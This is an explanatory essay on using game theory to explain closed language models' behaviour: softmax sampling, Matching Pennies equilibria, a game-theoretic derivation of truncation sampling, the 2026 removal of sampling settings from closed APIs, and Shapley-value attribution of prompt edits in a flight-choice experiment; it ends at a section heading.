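# Using game theory to explain the behaviour of closed language models

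## How a game can describe a model whose workings are hidden

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies situations in which each participant's outcome also depends on what the others do. Economists use it to analyse firms, bidders and voters. In recent years researchers have also applied it to large language models, the programs that write the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The strongest of these models are closed, which means that the companies that make them keep secret the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine every output) and most details of the training, and customers can use the models only through an interface. Anyone outside the company who wants to explain why such a model flatters its users, invents a citation or keeps a price high has to work from its inputs and outputs.

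Developers disclose little about their models, and less than they used to. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), in which university researchers score developers on what they disclose, gave thirteen companies a mean of 41 points out of 100, 17 fewer than a year earlier. Six of them, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information such as a model's size and architecture. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are easier to inspect, but their makers can be nearly as secretive about the rest. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release weights, scored 32 and 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the full recipe for its training data.

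### From a prompt to the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A rule called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability spreads. Suppose only three tokens have logits high enough to matter, and those logits are 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At temperature 0.5 the first token's probability rises to about 87 percent and the last token's falls below 2 percent. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities and adds it to the text. The network then computes new logits for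 the whole vocabulary, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

Training produces the logits. In pretraining, the network processes a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce an average penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If it gave that token a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6. The resulting network imitates text in general well. Companies then train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on human judgements. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the company adjusts the language model until its answers score higher with the reward model. Liu, Sun and Li (2024), in *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games*,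 describe these stages in the vocabulary of game-playing programs. Pretraining copies the play of an average answerer, and the later stages aim at the play of an ideal one.

### What an outsider can observe

A closed model's text output is always available, so anyone can estimate the probabilities of its answers by asking the same question many times and counting the results. More samples make the estimate more precise. If the true probability of an answer is 70 percent, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 samples and about 0.46 with 10,000.

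Some interfaces have also given out token probabilities directly. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced this feature for Google's Gemini models, with scores for the chosen token and its leading alternatives. Access has since narrowed. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer on Google's forum reported getting no probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though the older 2.5 Flash still returned them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and probability settings from their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model in that guide, does not offer. Under similar rules in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers must leave out the temperature and cannot switch off the reasoning that precedes an answer or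 supply the answer's opening words for the model to continue.

When a model reasons before it answers, it samples a long run of tokens before giving the visible "A" or "B". The frequency of each answer is then an average over many different runs of reasoning, and no single softmax step produces it. An explanation based on the probabilities at one step therefore fits open-weight models and older closed ones better than it fits the strongest closed models of late 2026.

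An outsider can still control the prompt. An experimenter can change one word or number in it, keep everything else the same, run both versions several hundred times and compare the results. Most evidence about closed models comes from such comparisons.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is a formal description of the players, the options each has, what each knows, and the payoff each gets from every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player. It doesn't have to be money, and the definition doesn't require the player to feel anything about it.

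In a lopsided version of the children's game Matching Pennies, two players each pick Heads or Tails at the same time. The Matcher wins if the picks agree, and wins more if both are Heads. The Opponent wins if the picks differ. Each cell of the payoff table gives the Matcher's payoff first.

| | Opponent picks Heads | Opponent picks Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher picks Heads | 3, −3 | −1, 1 |
| Matcher picks Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

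The game is zero-sum because the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. A player's best response is the option with the highest expected payoff given what that player believes about the others. If the Matcher believes that the Opponent picks Heads half the time, Heads has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 and Tails has an expected payoff of 0, so Heads is the best response.

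A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. No cell of the table qualifies, because in each one a player would do better by switching, so the players have to randomise. Let q be the probability that the Opponent picks Heads. Heads then gives the Matcher an average of 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1, and Tails gives 1 − 2q. The Matcher will randomise only if the two are equal, which happens at q = 1/3. The same calculation for the Opponent shows that the Matcher must also pick Heads with probability 1/3. At this equilibrium, the Matcher wins an average of 1/3 per round.

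So the Matcher mostly avoids the option with the biggest prize. If that prize rises from 3 to 7, and the Opponent's loss rises with it, the Matcher's equilibrium frequency of Heads falls further, to one in five. The Opponent now has more to lose by picking Heads, and will keep picking it sometimes only if the Matcher picks it less. This is the opposite of what the common-sense idea that bigger prizes attract more play would predict. Results like this make a game worth writing down, because nobody built the prediction in and an experimenter can test it by changing one number.

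A language model may not behave this way. *Failure to Mix* (2025) describes an experiment that gave several models an asymmetric Matching Pennies game, then gave them nearly the same problem as a story about business positioning. With the business story, the models were far less likely to consider the game-theoretic solution, and their answers varied chaotically. The payoffs had hardly changed, so they alone cannot explain the difference.

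### Players that are not language models

In game theory, a player is anything to which the theorist assigns options and payoffs. Applying game theory to language models therefore doesn't require two models to play each other, and much of the explanatory work treats other things as the players. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys this research and calls one branch of it "phenomenological understanding", meaning the use of classical game theory to explain observable patterns in what models write and in the limits of their training.

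Researchers have chosen different players for these games. In one group of studies, the players are the words of a prompt, which cooperate to produce an answer, and the Shapley value divides the credit among them. In another, the player is the sampler, the part of the program that picks tokens from the probabilities. The sampler commits to a rule, and the theorist imagines an adversary doing its worst against it, to find which rule holds up in the worst case. A third group treats the people who rate answers as voters with conflicting preferences, which training must combine. Other games are between a language model and its reward model, which grades its answers. As the language model changes, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from, so several researchers have designed training methods in which the two adapt to each other. One model can also supply both players, as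 in the "consensus game" of Jacob and colleagues, which aims to bring the answer a model generates into agreement with the answer it picks out as correct.

This freedom also lets researchers describe a situation in the vocabulary of a game when it lacks much of the substance. Liu and colleagues set up a proper game tree in which a user and a model take turns, each position is the text so far, and each move is a token. To interpret the stages of training, though, they hold the user's behaviour fixed. Only the model is then left adjusting to anything, and the game reduces to an ordinary problem of maximising a reward. Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, treat a company that adopts a model as a principal and the model as its agent, as if the company had hired a worker it cannot fully supervise. The comparison usefully sorts the company's difficulties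 into hidden characteristics (what it cannot learn before adoption) and hidden actions (what it cannot check afterwards). In the economic theory, however, the worker shirks because the worker benefits from shirking. Their example of a hidden action is a chatbot that answers a request for bomb-making instructions, and they do not explain what the chatbot gains by answering.

### The case for the method

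Sun and colleagues argue that such studies are particularly valuable because researchers often have to treat language models as black boxes, since the models are proprietary and very large. A company could end the secrecy by publishing its weights, but billions of numbers do not by themselves explain a model's behaviour, so the argument from size also applies to open-weight models. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) goes further and argues that explicit analysis of strategic play among language models is not feasible at all. On this view, researchers have to rely on experiments in which they run the game many times, vary one feature at a time, and compare average behaviour with the theoretical prediction.

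Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, claim a closer fit between the theory and the model. They point out that drawing a token by softmax is mathematically identical to a procedure economists have long used to describe human choice. The procedure adds a random shock from a bell-like distribution, called the Gumbel, to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. If the logits are the utilities and the temperature sets the size of the shocks, the two procedures give the same probabilities. Researchers can read these utilities directly from an open-weight model. For a closed model, Buchanan and Foster estimate them from repeated choices, as they would with human subjects.

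The identity is exact, but it holds for any logits, including those of an untrained network with random weights. Since no behaviour could contradict it, it does not yet explain behaviour. A more substantive test is whether the supposed utilities stay the same under changes that should not affect them. Buchanan and Foster tested this by asking twelve models to choose between investments, for example one with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another with a return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent. In several respects the choices resembled those of a coherent investor. The models ranked the assets consistently and rejected options that were worse in every respect, and all of them showed some aversion to risk. But moving an option to another place in the menu could change its apparent value, and so could adding a third asset that nobody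 should want.

The formula shows the problem with that second result. Under softmax, the odds of A against B are exp((u_A − u_B)/τ), which does not depend on any third option. If the logits were fixed utilities, adding C would leave these odds unchanged. In a language model, however, adding C changes the prompt, so the network recomputes every logit, and nothing in the architecture keeps the odds the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, the version and the subject, and that researchers should treat them as "diagnostics of a trained system" and not as proof of a stable utility function. Sun and colleagues describe the use of game theory to understand text generation as still in its early stages, and note that tests of rationality designed for people may be poorly suited to a next-token predictor.

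### Acting as if, and computing

What, then, does someone assert who explains a model's behaviour by a game? There are two possible assertions, and they need different evidence.

An as-if explanation predicts behaviour by treating a system as if it pursued a goal, without claiming that it computes that way. The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic defence in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), arguing that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. His best-known illustration (reprinted on the economics site Evonomics) is the expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict well by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the paths of the balls and calculates them in an instant. Nobody believes that billiard players do this, but we trust the prediction because they would not be experts unless they could somehow reach much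 the same result. The essay has divided economists ever since.

A stronger claim, about mechanism, is that something inside the network works as a payoff, or as a belief about the other player, and that the model's choice depends on it. This claim must be right about the intermediate steps as well as the choices. If a researcher alters the supposed belief, the choice should change accordingly. Researchers need access to the weights to test this. The outputs of a closed model can at most show that the mechanism is plausible.

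The as-if claim is weaker, but it must still predict choices in circumstances that played no part in constructing it. Friedman's billiard argument also assumes that something has weeded out the bad players. Training does this for language models, which gives a rough guide to where as-if explanations deserve trust. Training on a reward model's scores selects directly for high scores, so it is reasonable to expect behaviour that looks like score-seeking. An experimenter who types payoffs into a prompt does not have the same reason to expect payoff-seeking, because training may never have rewarded the model for earning those payoffs. An as-if explanation that works for one version of a model may also fail for the next, which the company may have trained differently. Researchers with a correct account of the mechanism would at least know what to look for in the new version.

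Friedman argued that if one hypothesis fits the available facts, infinitely many do. For example, if a tax on a commodity raises its price by exactly the amount of the tax, the explanation could be competition with a flat supply curve or a monopoly facing a suitably shaped demand curve. Further evidence can eliminate some hypotheses but never all except one, so researchers choose among the rest by their simplicity and by their fruitfulness, meaning how precise and wide-ranging their predictions are. He added that economists can seldom run the experiments that would eliminate more hypotheses. Researchers studying closed models are better placed, since they can write a new prompt whenever two explanations predict different responses to it.

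### Four questions for every case

These considerations lead to four questions, which each of the later cases has to face.

1. Who are the players? A player needs options, and in most games of interest it also needs someone else whose choices matter to it. If only one party ever adjusts, the account is a theory of optimisation, possibly a good one, and talk of equilibrium adds nothing to it.

2. Where do the payoffs come from? The experimenter may have stated them in the prompt, or they may follow from a known training objective, or the theorist may simply have assumed them. Inferring them from the very behaviour they are supposed to explain is the riskiest course, since different payoffs can lead to the same choices.

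3. What does the model predict that nobody built into it? If a theorist picks the payoffs so that agreeable answers come out ahead, the prediction that answers will be agreeable is no achievement. The fall in Heads when the prize for Heads goes up is a prediction of the right kind, because it follows from the structure of the game and could easily have turned out false.

4. What simpler account predicts the same? Suppose that a language model, cast as the Matcher, picks Tails two times in three. That is the equilibrium frequency, but it is also what one would see if the model merely leaned towards whichever option the prompt mentioned last. Swapping the order of the two words, or raising the prize to 7, would tell the explanations apart.

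## Why random sampling writes better text than picking the likeliest words

A decoding strategy is the rule that turns a language model's next-token probabilities into text. Some strategies pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or search for the most probable passage as a whole. These work well for translation, mathematics and computer code. In open-ended writing, such as a story or an essay, they produce dull, repetitive text, and choosing words partly at random works much better. This is odd, because pretraining raises the probability the model gives to text that people wrote.

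Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used OpenAI's GPT-2 Large to demonstrate the problem in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Their prompt was a mock news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which extends several promising passages side by side (32 of them here) and keeps the most probable, ended up repeating the name of Mexico's national university. Pure sampling, which draws each token from the model's full list of probabilities, produced "cattle called Bolivian Cavalleros" and became less coherent from there. Human prose is less probable under the model than text from beam search and other maximisation methods, but more probable than text from pure sampling.

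### Cutting off the tail

The usual remedies still sample at random, but make improbable tokens rarer or remove them. Suppose that after the words "She opened the" a model gives "door" a probability of 0.4, "letter" 0.4, "window" 0.15 and "Tuesday" 0.05. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, so with k = 2 it picks "door" half the time and "letter" half the time. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, "door" and "letter" add up to only 0.8, so "window" is kept too, and the chances become 42, 42 and 16 percent. Temperature sampling keeps every token. Setting the temperature to τ is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling, which at τ = 0.5 gives 46, 46, 7 and 1 percent.

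Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling because no single k suits every position in a text. Dozens of nouns could follow "She opened the", but hardly anything except "America" could follow "the United States of". A small k makes the text bland in the first case, and a large k lets in absurd words in the second.

They blamed the failures of pure sampling on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together receive too much probability. If each draw has a 1 percent chance of producing a bad token, a text of 200 tokens has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one, and everything after it has to continue from there.

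### A game against Nature

Truncation began as a rule of thumb. Chen, Hagrass and Klusowski (2024), in *Decoding Game*, derive it from a game between a Strategist, who decides how to write, and Nature, who decides what human language is really like. The Strategist moves first and picks q, the probabilities with which it will write each token. Nature sees q and then picks p, the true probabilities, which may differ from the model's estimates p̂ by a limited amount. The Strategist's payoff is the expected logarithm of the true probability of the token it writes. The game is zero-sum, so Nature tries to make that number as low as possible:

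max over q of [ min over p of Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ ], where p lies within distance ε of p̂

The distance is total variation, the amount of probability that must move between tokens to turn p̂ into p. With ε = 0.1, Nature can move up to a tenth of the total probability.

Nature can set the true probability of any token whose estimated probability is ε or less to zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so giving such a token any chance of being chosen makes the Strategist's worst-case payoff minus infinity. The Strategist therefore has to exclude all these tokens.

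For the tokens that remain, Nature does the most damage by taking its whole budget from one of them, because the logarithm falls more and more steeply as a probability shrinks. It gives what it takes to a token the Strategist never writes. Attacking token i in this way costs the Strategist qᵢ log(p̂ᵢ/(p̂ᵢ − ε)), and Nature picks the token for which the cost is highest. The Strategist is therefore maximising

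Σᵢ qᵢ log p̂ᵢ − maxᵢ [ qᵢ log(p̂ᵢ/(p̂ᵢ − ε)) ]

The first term alone would favour the single most probable token. The second is a regulariser, a penalty that pulls the solution away from extremes, and it grows with the Strategist's exposure on its most vulnerable token. Chen and colleagues derive this penalty from the adversary in the game. They argue that inventing a penalty just to make top-k come out best is easy but explains nothing.

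The solution has a closed form. Let wᵢ = ε / log(p̂ᵢ/(p̂ᵢ − ε)). The best strategy keeps the leading tokens down to some cutoff and writes each with a probability proportional to wᵢ. These weights make every surviving token equally costly to lose, so Nature is indifferent about which one to attack, much as each player in Matching Pennies randomises so as to leave the other indifferent. With the tokens in order of probability, number I survives if its estimate exceeds ε and

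Σ wᵢ log(p̂ᵢ/p̂_I) ≤ ε, summing over the tokens ahead of it

For the second most likely token, this simplifies to p̂₂ ≥ p̂₁ − ε. The token is kept only if Nature's budget ε is large enough to lower the top token's probability to p̂₂.

When ε is small compared with p̂ᵢ, log(p̂ᵢ/(p̂ᵢ − ε)) is roughly ε/p̂ᵢ, so wᵢ is roughly p̂ᵢ. Cutting the tail and rescaling the rest, as top-k and nucleus sampling do, is therefore a first-order approximation to the best strategy. The approximation can be close: for example, if two tokens with estimates of 0.5 and 0.45 survive and ε is 0.1, the exact solution picks the likelier one 53.0 percent of the time and plain rescaling picks it 52.6 percent. However, the best strategy does not keep a fixed number of tokens, as top-k does, or a fixed share of the probability, as nucleus sampling does. Reproducing nucleus sampling exactly requires choosing a new ε at every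 step.

Chen and colleagues also replace the logarithm with other payoff functions. Only the logarithm makes plain rescaling optimal to first order, and another family of functions yields temperature sampling.

### The four tokens again

With the estimates for "She opened the" and a budget of 0.1, the Strategist's options compare as follows.

| Strategist's choice | Nature's worst reply | Guaranteed expected log-probability |
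|---|---|---|
| Always "door" | Cuts "door" to 0.3 | −1.20 |
| "door" or "letter", half each | Cuts either one to 0.3 | −1.06 |
| Top three, in proportion to the estimates | Cuts "window" to 0.05 | −1.24 |
| All four, in proportion to the estimates | Cuts "Tuesday" to 0 | No lower bound |

If the estimates were right, always writing "door" would score −0.92, and so would choosing evenly between "door" and "letter". The mixture does better against Nature because an attack on one word hurts only half the time. Adding "window" to the mixture lowers the guaranteed score below that of greedy decoding, because Nature can cut the probability of "window" by two thirds.

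The example also shows how little randomness the game's best strategy involves. If the estimate for "letter" had been 0.29 instead of 0.4, the best strategy would have been to write "door" every time.

### The GPT-2 experiments

Chen and colleagues built a sampler called Game sampling from the theory and used it to continue 5,000 web articles from the first 35 tokens of each. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty described earlier (the negative log-probability per token), so low values mean predictable text. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of machine-written texts resembles a human-written one, and higher is better.

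| Strategy | Perplexity | Texts with a repeated phrase | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game sampling | 11.3 | 0.3% | 0.958 |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.95) | 14.6 | 0.3% | 0.955 |
| Pure sampling | 23.5 | 0.04% | 0.942 |
| Greedy decoding | 2.4 | 67% | 0.065 |
| Human text | 12.3 | 0.2% | – |

Greedy decoding clearly failed. Game sampling beat nucleus sampling only by a tiny margin, and not on every model. The two tied on GPT-2 Medium, and nucleus sampling won on GPT-2 Large, by 0.954 to 0.947. On Llama-2-7B, the most recent model in the test, Game sampling scored 0.858 and lost to a sampler that scored 0.890, which came from a rival theory proposed in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023).

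Chen and colleagues chose the settings for each strategy using the same MAUVE score they reported, and Game sampling has two settings to tune while nucleus sampling has one. Extra tuning can produce a lead of this size. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) report in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* that min-p, another truncation rule with promising early results, lost its advantage once other researchers tuned all the samplers equally.

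A more serious problem is that the best-performing settings fall outside the theory. The theorems require ε to be smaller than the top token's probability, but Chen and colleagues dropped this condition to get better results, using values of 0.95 and 0.99. With a budget of 0.95, Nature could reduce the probability of any token estimated at 0.95 or less to zero, and at most positions in a text no strategy would guarantee anything. The best results also came at temperatures around 2, for which the payoff function is 2(√x − 1) instead of the logarithm. This function never falls below −2, so it lacks the infinite penalty that justified cutting the tail. The experiments show that a truncation rule of roughly this shape works, but they do not test the derivation.

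There appears to be no published test of Game sampling on models more recent than Llama-2. Khanbayov and Kurban compared nine samplers on newer open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but did not include it. Their results suggest that a test of Game sampling would need to be large. Different samplers nearly always wrote different text, yet in the eight pairs whose accuracy they compared on school mathematics problems, the scores differed by less than 2.4 percentage points. Detecting a one-point difference, with one answer per question and an ordinary paired comparison, would take more than 14,000 questions. Their tasks all required short answers, and the choice of sampler may matter less for these than for a story.

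### Explanations without an adversary

Finlayson and colleagues make the older idea of an unreliable tail precise. If the model never underestimates the log-probability of any token by more than δ, every token receives at least exp(−δ) times its true probability. These minimums add up to exp(−δ), so a token that people would never write can receive at most the remaining 1 − exp(−δ). Cutting every token below this threshold therefore removes all the impossible ones, along with some good ones. One source of such errors is the softmax bottleneck. A network computes the logits for its whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot produce some distributions however long it is trained.

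This guarantee is as demanding as the one from the game. If the model may underestimate a log-probability by 0.1, the safe threshold is about 0.095, and in many positions most of the reasonable words would fall below it. Chen and colleagues add that the theory does not explain why the surviving probabilities should all grow by the same factor. However, this uniform rescaling follows from the ordinary rule for conditional probability once one decides that the next token is not in the tail.

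The two accounts differ more deeply over why one should sample at all. In the Decoding Game, greedy decoding is optimal when the budget is zero, so randomness only protects against the model's mistakes and a perfect model would need none. A biased coin suggests that even a perfect model should sample. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable record of a hundred tosses is a hundred heads, which in practice nobody will ever see. The most probable essay would be just as untypical, even if the model's probabilities were exactly right. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses decision theory to explain that choosing the most probable text is optimal only if one text counts as right and all others count as equally wrong, so it is the wrong goal for writing even when it can be reached.

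Holtzman and colleagues argued that a good decoder should produce text with the same perplexity as human text, rather than the lowest possible perplexity. Chen and colleagues also count closeness to human perplexity as success in their experiments, although the Strategist's objective in their game is to make its text as probable as possible.

Their results across model sizes bear on the disagreement. Larger GPT-2 models predict human text better, with a perplexity of 12.3 for the largest against 21.6 for the smallest. Nature's budget should therefore shrink as the models grow, and the best strategy should move towards greedy decoding. But from the smallest model to the largest, greedy decoding's MAUVE score rose only from 0.016 to 0.065, while pure sampling's rose from 0.845 to 0.942, almost matching nucleus sampling's. The best setting for nucleus sampling rose from 0.9 to 0.95, which means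 less truncation. This is what one would expect if sampling helps by imitating the variety of human text and truncation helps by removing errors in the tail. Llama-2-7B fits this explanation less well, since greedy decoding scored 0.537 there, but pure sampling still scored much higher, at 0.813.

Locally typical sampling applies the idea of matching human text to each token. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and this method keeps the tokens whose surprisal is close to the average surprisal under the model's probabilities at that point. Unlike the Decoding Game, it sometimes discards the most probable token. Khanbayov and Kurban found that this happened at 8.8 percent of steps under a strict setting. On GPT-2 XL the method scored 0.932, below even pure sampling, so matching surprisal at every step seems to take the idea too literally.

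Common sampling methods can also be derived without an adversary or a theory of human surprisal. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (Noarov, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) derives top-k by assuming that the true distribution has only a few possible tokens and finding the best way to recover it from noisy estimates. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) presents the common samplers as solutions to a single optimisation problem with different penalties. Because truncation can be derived in so many ways, its success is weak evidence for any one of them.

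### One step at a time, against nobody

The game that Chen and colleagues solve covers only one token. A game over a whole passage would have to consider every possible continuation, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ passages of 100 tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that solving the one-token game separately at each step gives the best worst-case result among strategies that do not look ahead at the model's later predictions. But repetition, the most striking symptom of greedy decoding, develops over many steps. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one, so a loop strengthens itself. A one-token game cannot represent such a loop or explain how it starts.

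The game's adversary, Nature, also has no real counterpart. Human language does not change to make a language model perform badly, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their game is equivalent to robust optimisation, which means choosing whatever does best in the worst case. Assuming an adversary is a form of caution, and it is sensible when designing a sampler without knowing where a model's errors lie. It is a weaker explanation of why existing samplers work, because a sampler's average performance depends on where the errors actually fall, which need not be where they would do the most harm.

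The consensus game, by contrast, has two parties that both adjust. A language model can either generate an answer or judge a list of candidate answers, and in *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) treat these two uses as players. The generator receives a signal about whether to be correct and tries to convey it through its choice of answer, and the discriminator tries to recover the signal. A procedure that needs no further training finds an approximate equilibrium and ranks the answers by it. With this method, LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, outperformed models with 65 billion and 540 billion on several benchmarks. Jacob and colleagues use the equilibrium to get better answers. They do not suggest that a model reaches it when answering normally, so the improvement does little to explain why a model gives the answers it normally does.

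### The controls on closed models in 2026

An outsider would have to change a closed model's sampler to test any of these accounts, and companies have been removing the settings that allow this. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as removed from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the same three settings can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, but the older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. A table in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that the older GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none".

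Google's newer models accept the three sampling settings but don't use them, according to a blog post by Schmalbach, a software developer, that cites the company's migration guide. However, a sample request for Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still sets all three. An experimenter who changed the temperature on Gemini 3.6 Flash and found that the text stayed just as varied might mistake this for a property of the model, when the setting had never reached the sampler.

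## Which words in a prompt produced the answer

As sampling controls disappear, the prompt is the main thing an outsider can still change. Deleting a word and asking again shows whether that word mattered, but the result can mislead when words work together. Suppose a model judges whether a review containing the words "not good" is favourable. The effect of "good" on the verdict depends on whether "not" comes before it, so "good" has no single effect to measure.

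Business partners face a similar problem when they split a profit that none of them could have made alone. Cooperative game theory studies how to divide what players achieve together. Its players are either present or absent, and they don't choose between options or try to outguess one another as the players of Matching Pennies do. The best-known method of division is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

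### Averaging over every order

To apply the rule to a prompt, a researcher divides the text into pieces, which are the players, and picks a number describing the model's response as the joint result. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out that a language model is a classifier, since it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so older methods for explaining classifiers also apply to it. If the answer is either A or B, a convenient number is the log-odds, log(P(A)/P(B)), which is 0 when the two answers are equally likely and about 2.2 when A has a probability of 90 percent.

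Let v(S) be the log-odds for a prompt that contains only the pieces in the set S, minus the log-odds for a prompt that contains none of them. With n pieces in all, the Shapley value of piece i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summing over every set S that leaves out i

The second bracket is the change in the score when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the score when i is added, taken over every order of adding the pieces.

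In the review example, let the score be the log-odds of a favourable verdict. It is 0 with neither word, +2 with "good" alone, −1 with "not" alone and −2 with both.

| Order of joining | "good" adds | "not" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | +2 | −4 |
| "not", then "good" | −1 | −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.5 | −2.5 |

The two credits add up to −2, the score of the full phrase. But "good" gets a credit of +0.5 even though adding it to the rest of the phrase lowers the score from −1 to −2. The credit combines that effect with the effect of "good" on its own, and "good" doesn't appear on its own in this review.

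Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the total, v(N), where N is the set of all players.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get the same credit.
- Null player: a player that never changes the score gets zero.
- Additivity: if a game's score is the sum of the scores of two other games, each player's credit is the sum of its credits in those games.

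Deleting one word at a time fails the first test. In the example, this method gives "good" a contribution of −1 and "not" a contribution of −4, which add up to −5, although the total to divide is −2. Deletion can also miss a word's influence. If a prompt states the same fact twice and either statement alone would raise the score by 2, deleting one changes nothing, while the Shapley value gives each a credit of 1. *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* describes this problem in models' written reasoning, where the output may depend on several earlier tokens together, so that changing any one of them has little effect.

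### A choice between two flights

Market researchers have begun to use language models as stand-ins for customers, asking them which of two products they prefer. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) uses the Shapley value to check what influences the models' answers. The current version, dated November 2026, is a thorough rewrite.

Its main example offers a choice between Flight A, which costs $200 and takes 5 hours, and Flight B, which costs $350 and takes 2 hours. The model must answer with a single letter. Giving each flight either price and either travel time produces sixteen versions of the question. In four the flights are identical, in ten one flight is clearly better, and in two, including the main example, the cheaper flight is slower. Mohammadi built sixteen hotel questions and sixteen smartphone questions the same way.

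The four models are all open-weight: Qwen 3.8 27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer, and Google's Gemma 4 in two sizes, 31B and 12B. Mohammadi turned their reasoning off, or down to its lowest level in Muse Glimmer, so that the first token was the answer. Mohammadi then read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, so the results contain no sampling noise.

A first test added characters after the flight question without changing its words. Four invisible zero-width spaces raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, making that flight its more likely answer. Adding a fifth brought the probability to exactly 0.5. Five blank lines after the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593, a drop that would not show up in a record of only the preferred flight.

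By comparison, Gemma 4 31B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight barely changed, never exceeding one in a thousand as Mohammadi added up to 200 blank lines. But its log-odds varied by 5.19, the most of the four models. When a probability is near 0 or 1, its log-odds can change a lot while the probability barely moves, so this instability would matter little to someone counting choices. It could matter a lot if another change to the question made the model's choice between the two flights closer to even.

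### Ten small edits and a $150 price change

Mohammadi set up an "edit game" to compare the effects of wording and price. Its players are edits to a complete question. Four edits change words, such as "costs" to "is priced at", and six change only formatting, such as replacing a comma with a semicolon. The eleventh changes the price of Flight A by $150. Each edit is either made or not, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 versions of the question. Mohammadi scored them all, so the Shapley values are exact.

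With Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the sixteen flight questions. With the two Gemma models, the price change received more on three quarters of the questions. The total for the edits adds up the sizes of ten credits, and no single edit came close to the price change. The largest median credit for any edit to the flight questions was 0.68 log-odds, for rewriting the answer instruction with Qwen, compared with 3.88 for the price change with the same model.

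The edits also changed the effect of the price. Raising Flight A's price lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds of A by 3.25 in the original wording and by 2.50 after all ten edits. Some edits had opposite effects depending on which other edits were in place. Putting both flights on one line raised the log-odds of A by 0.38 when it was the only edit, but lowered them by 0.38 when the other nine were already in place. Its Shapley value, calculated with the price left unchanged, was −0.08, close to the zero that an edit with no effect would get.

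Mohammadi also calculated the value of a saved hour implied by each wording, by fitting the log-odds to the differences in price and travel time and dividing one slope by the other. Across 1,024 wordings, Muse Glimmer's implied value ran from about $47 to $86 an hour, while the other three models' values stayed between $44 and $65. For those three, at least, this value, which is the figure a market researcher would want, is steadier than the shifts in individual answers might suggest.

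### Forty-nine words and their credits

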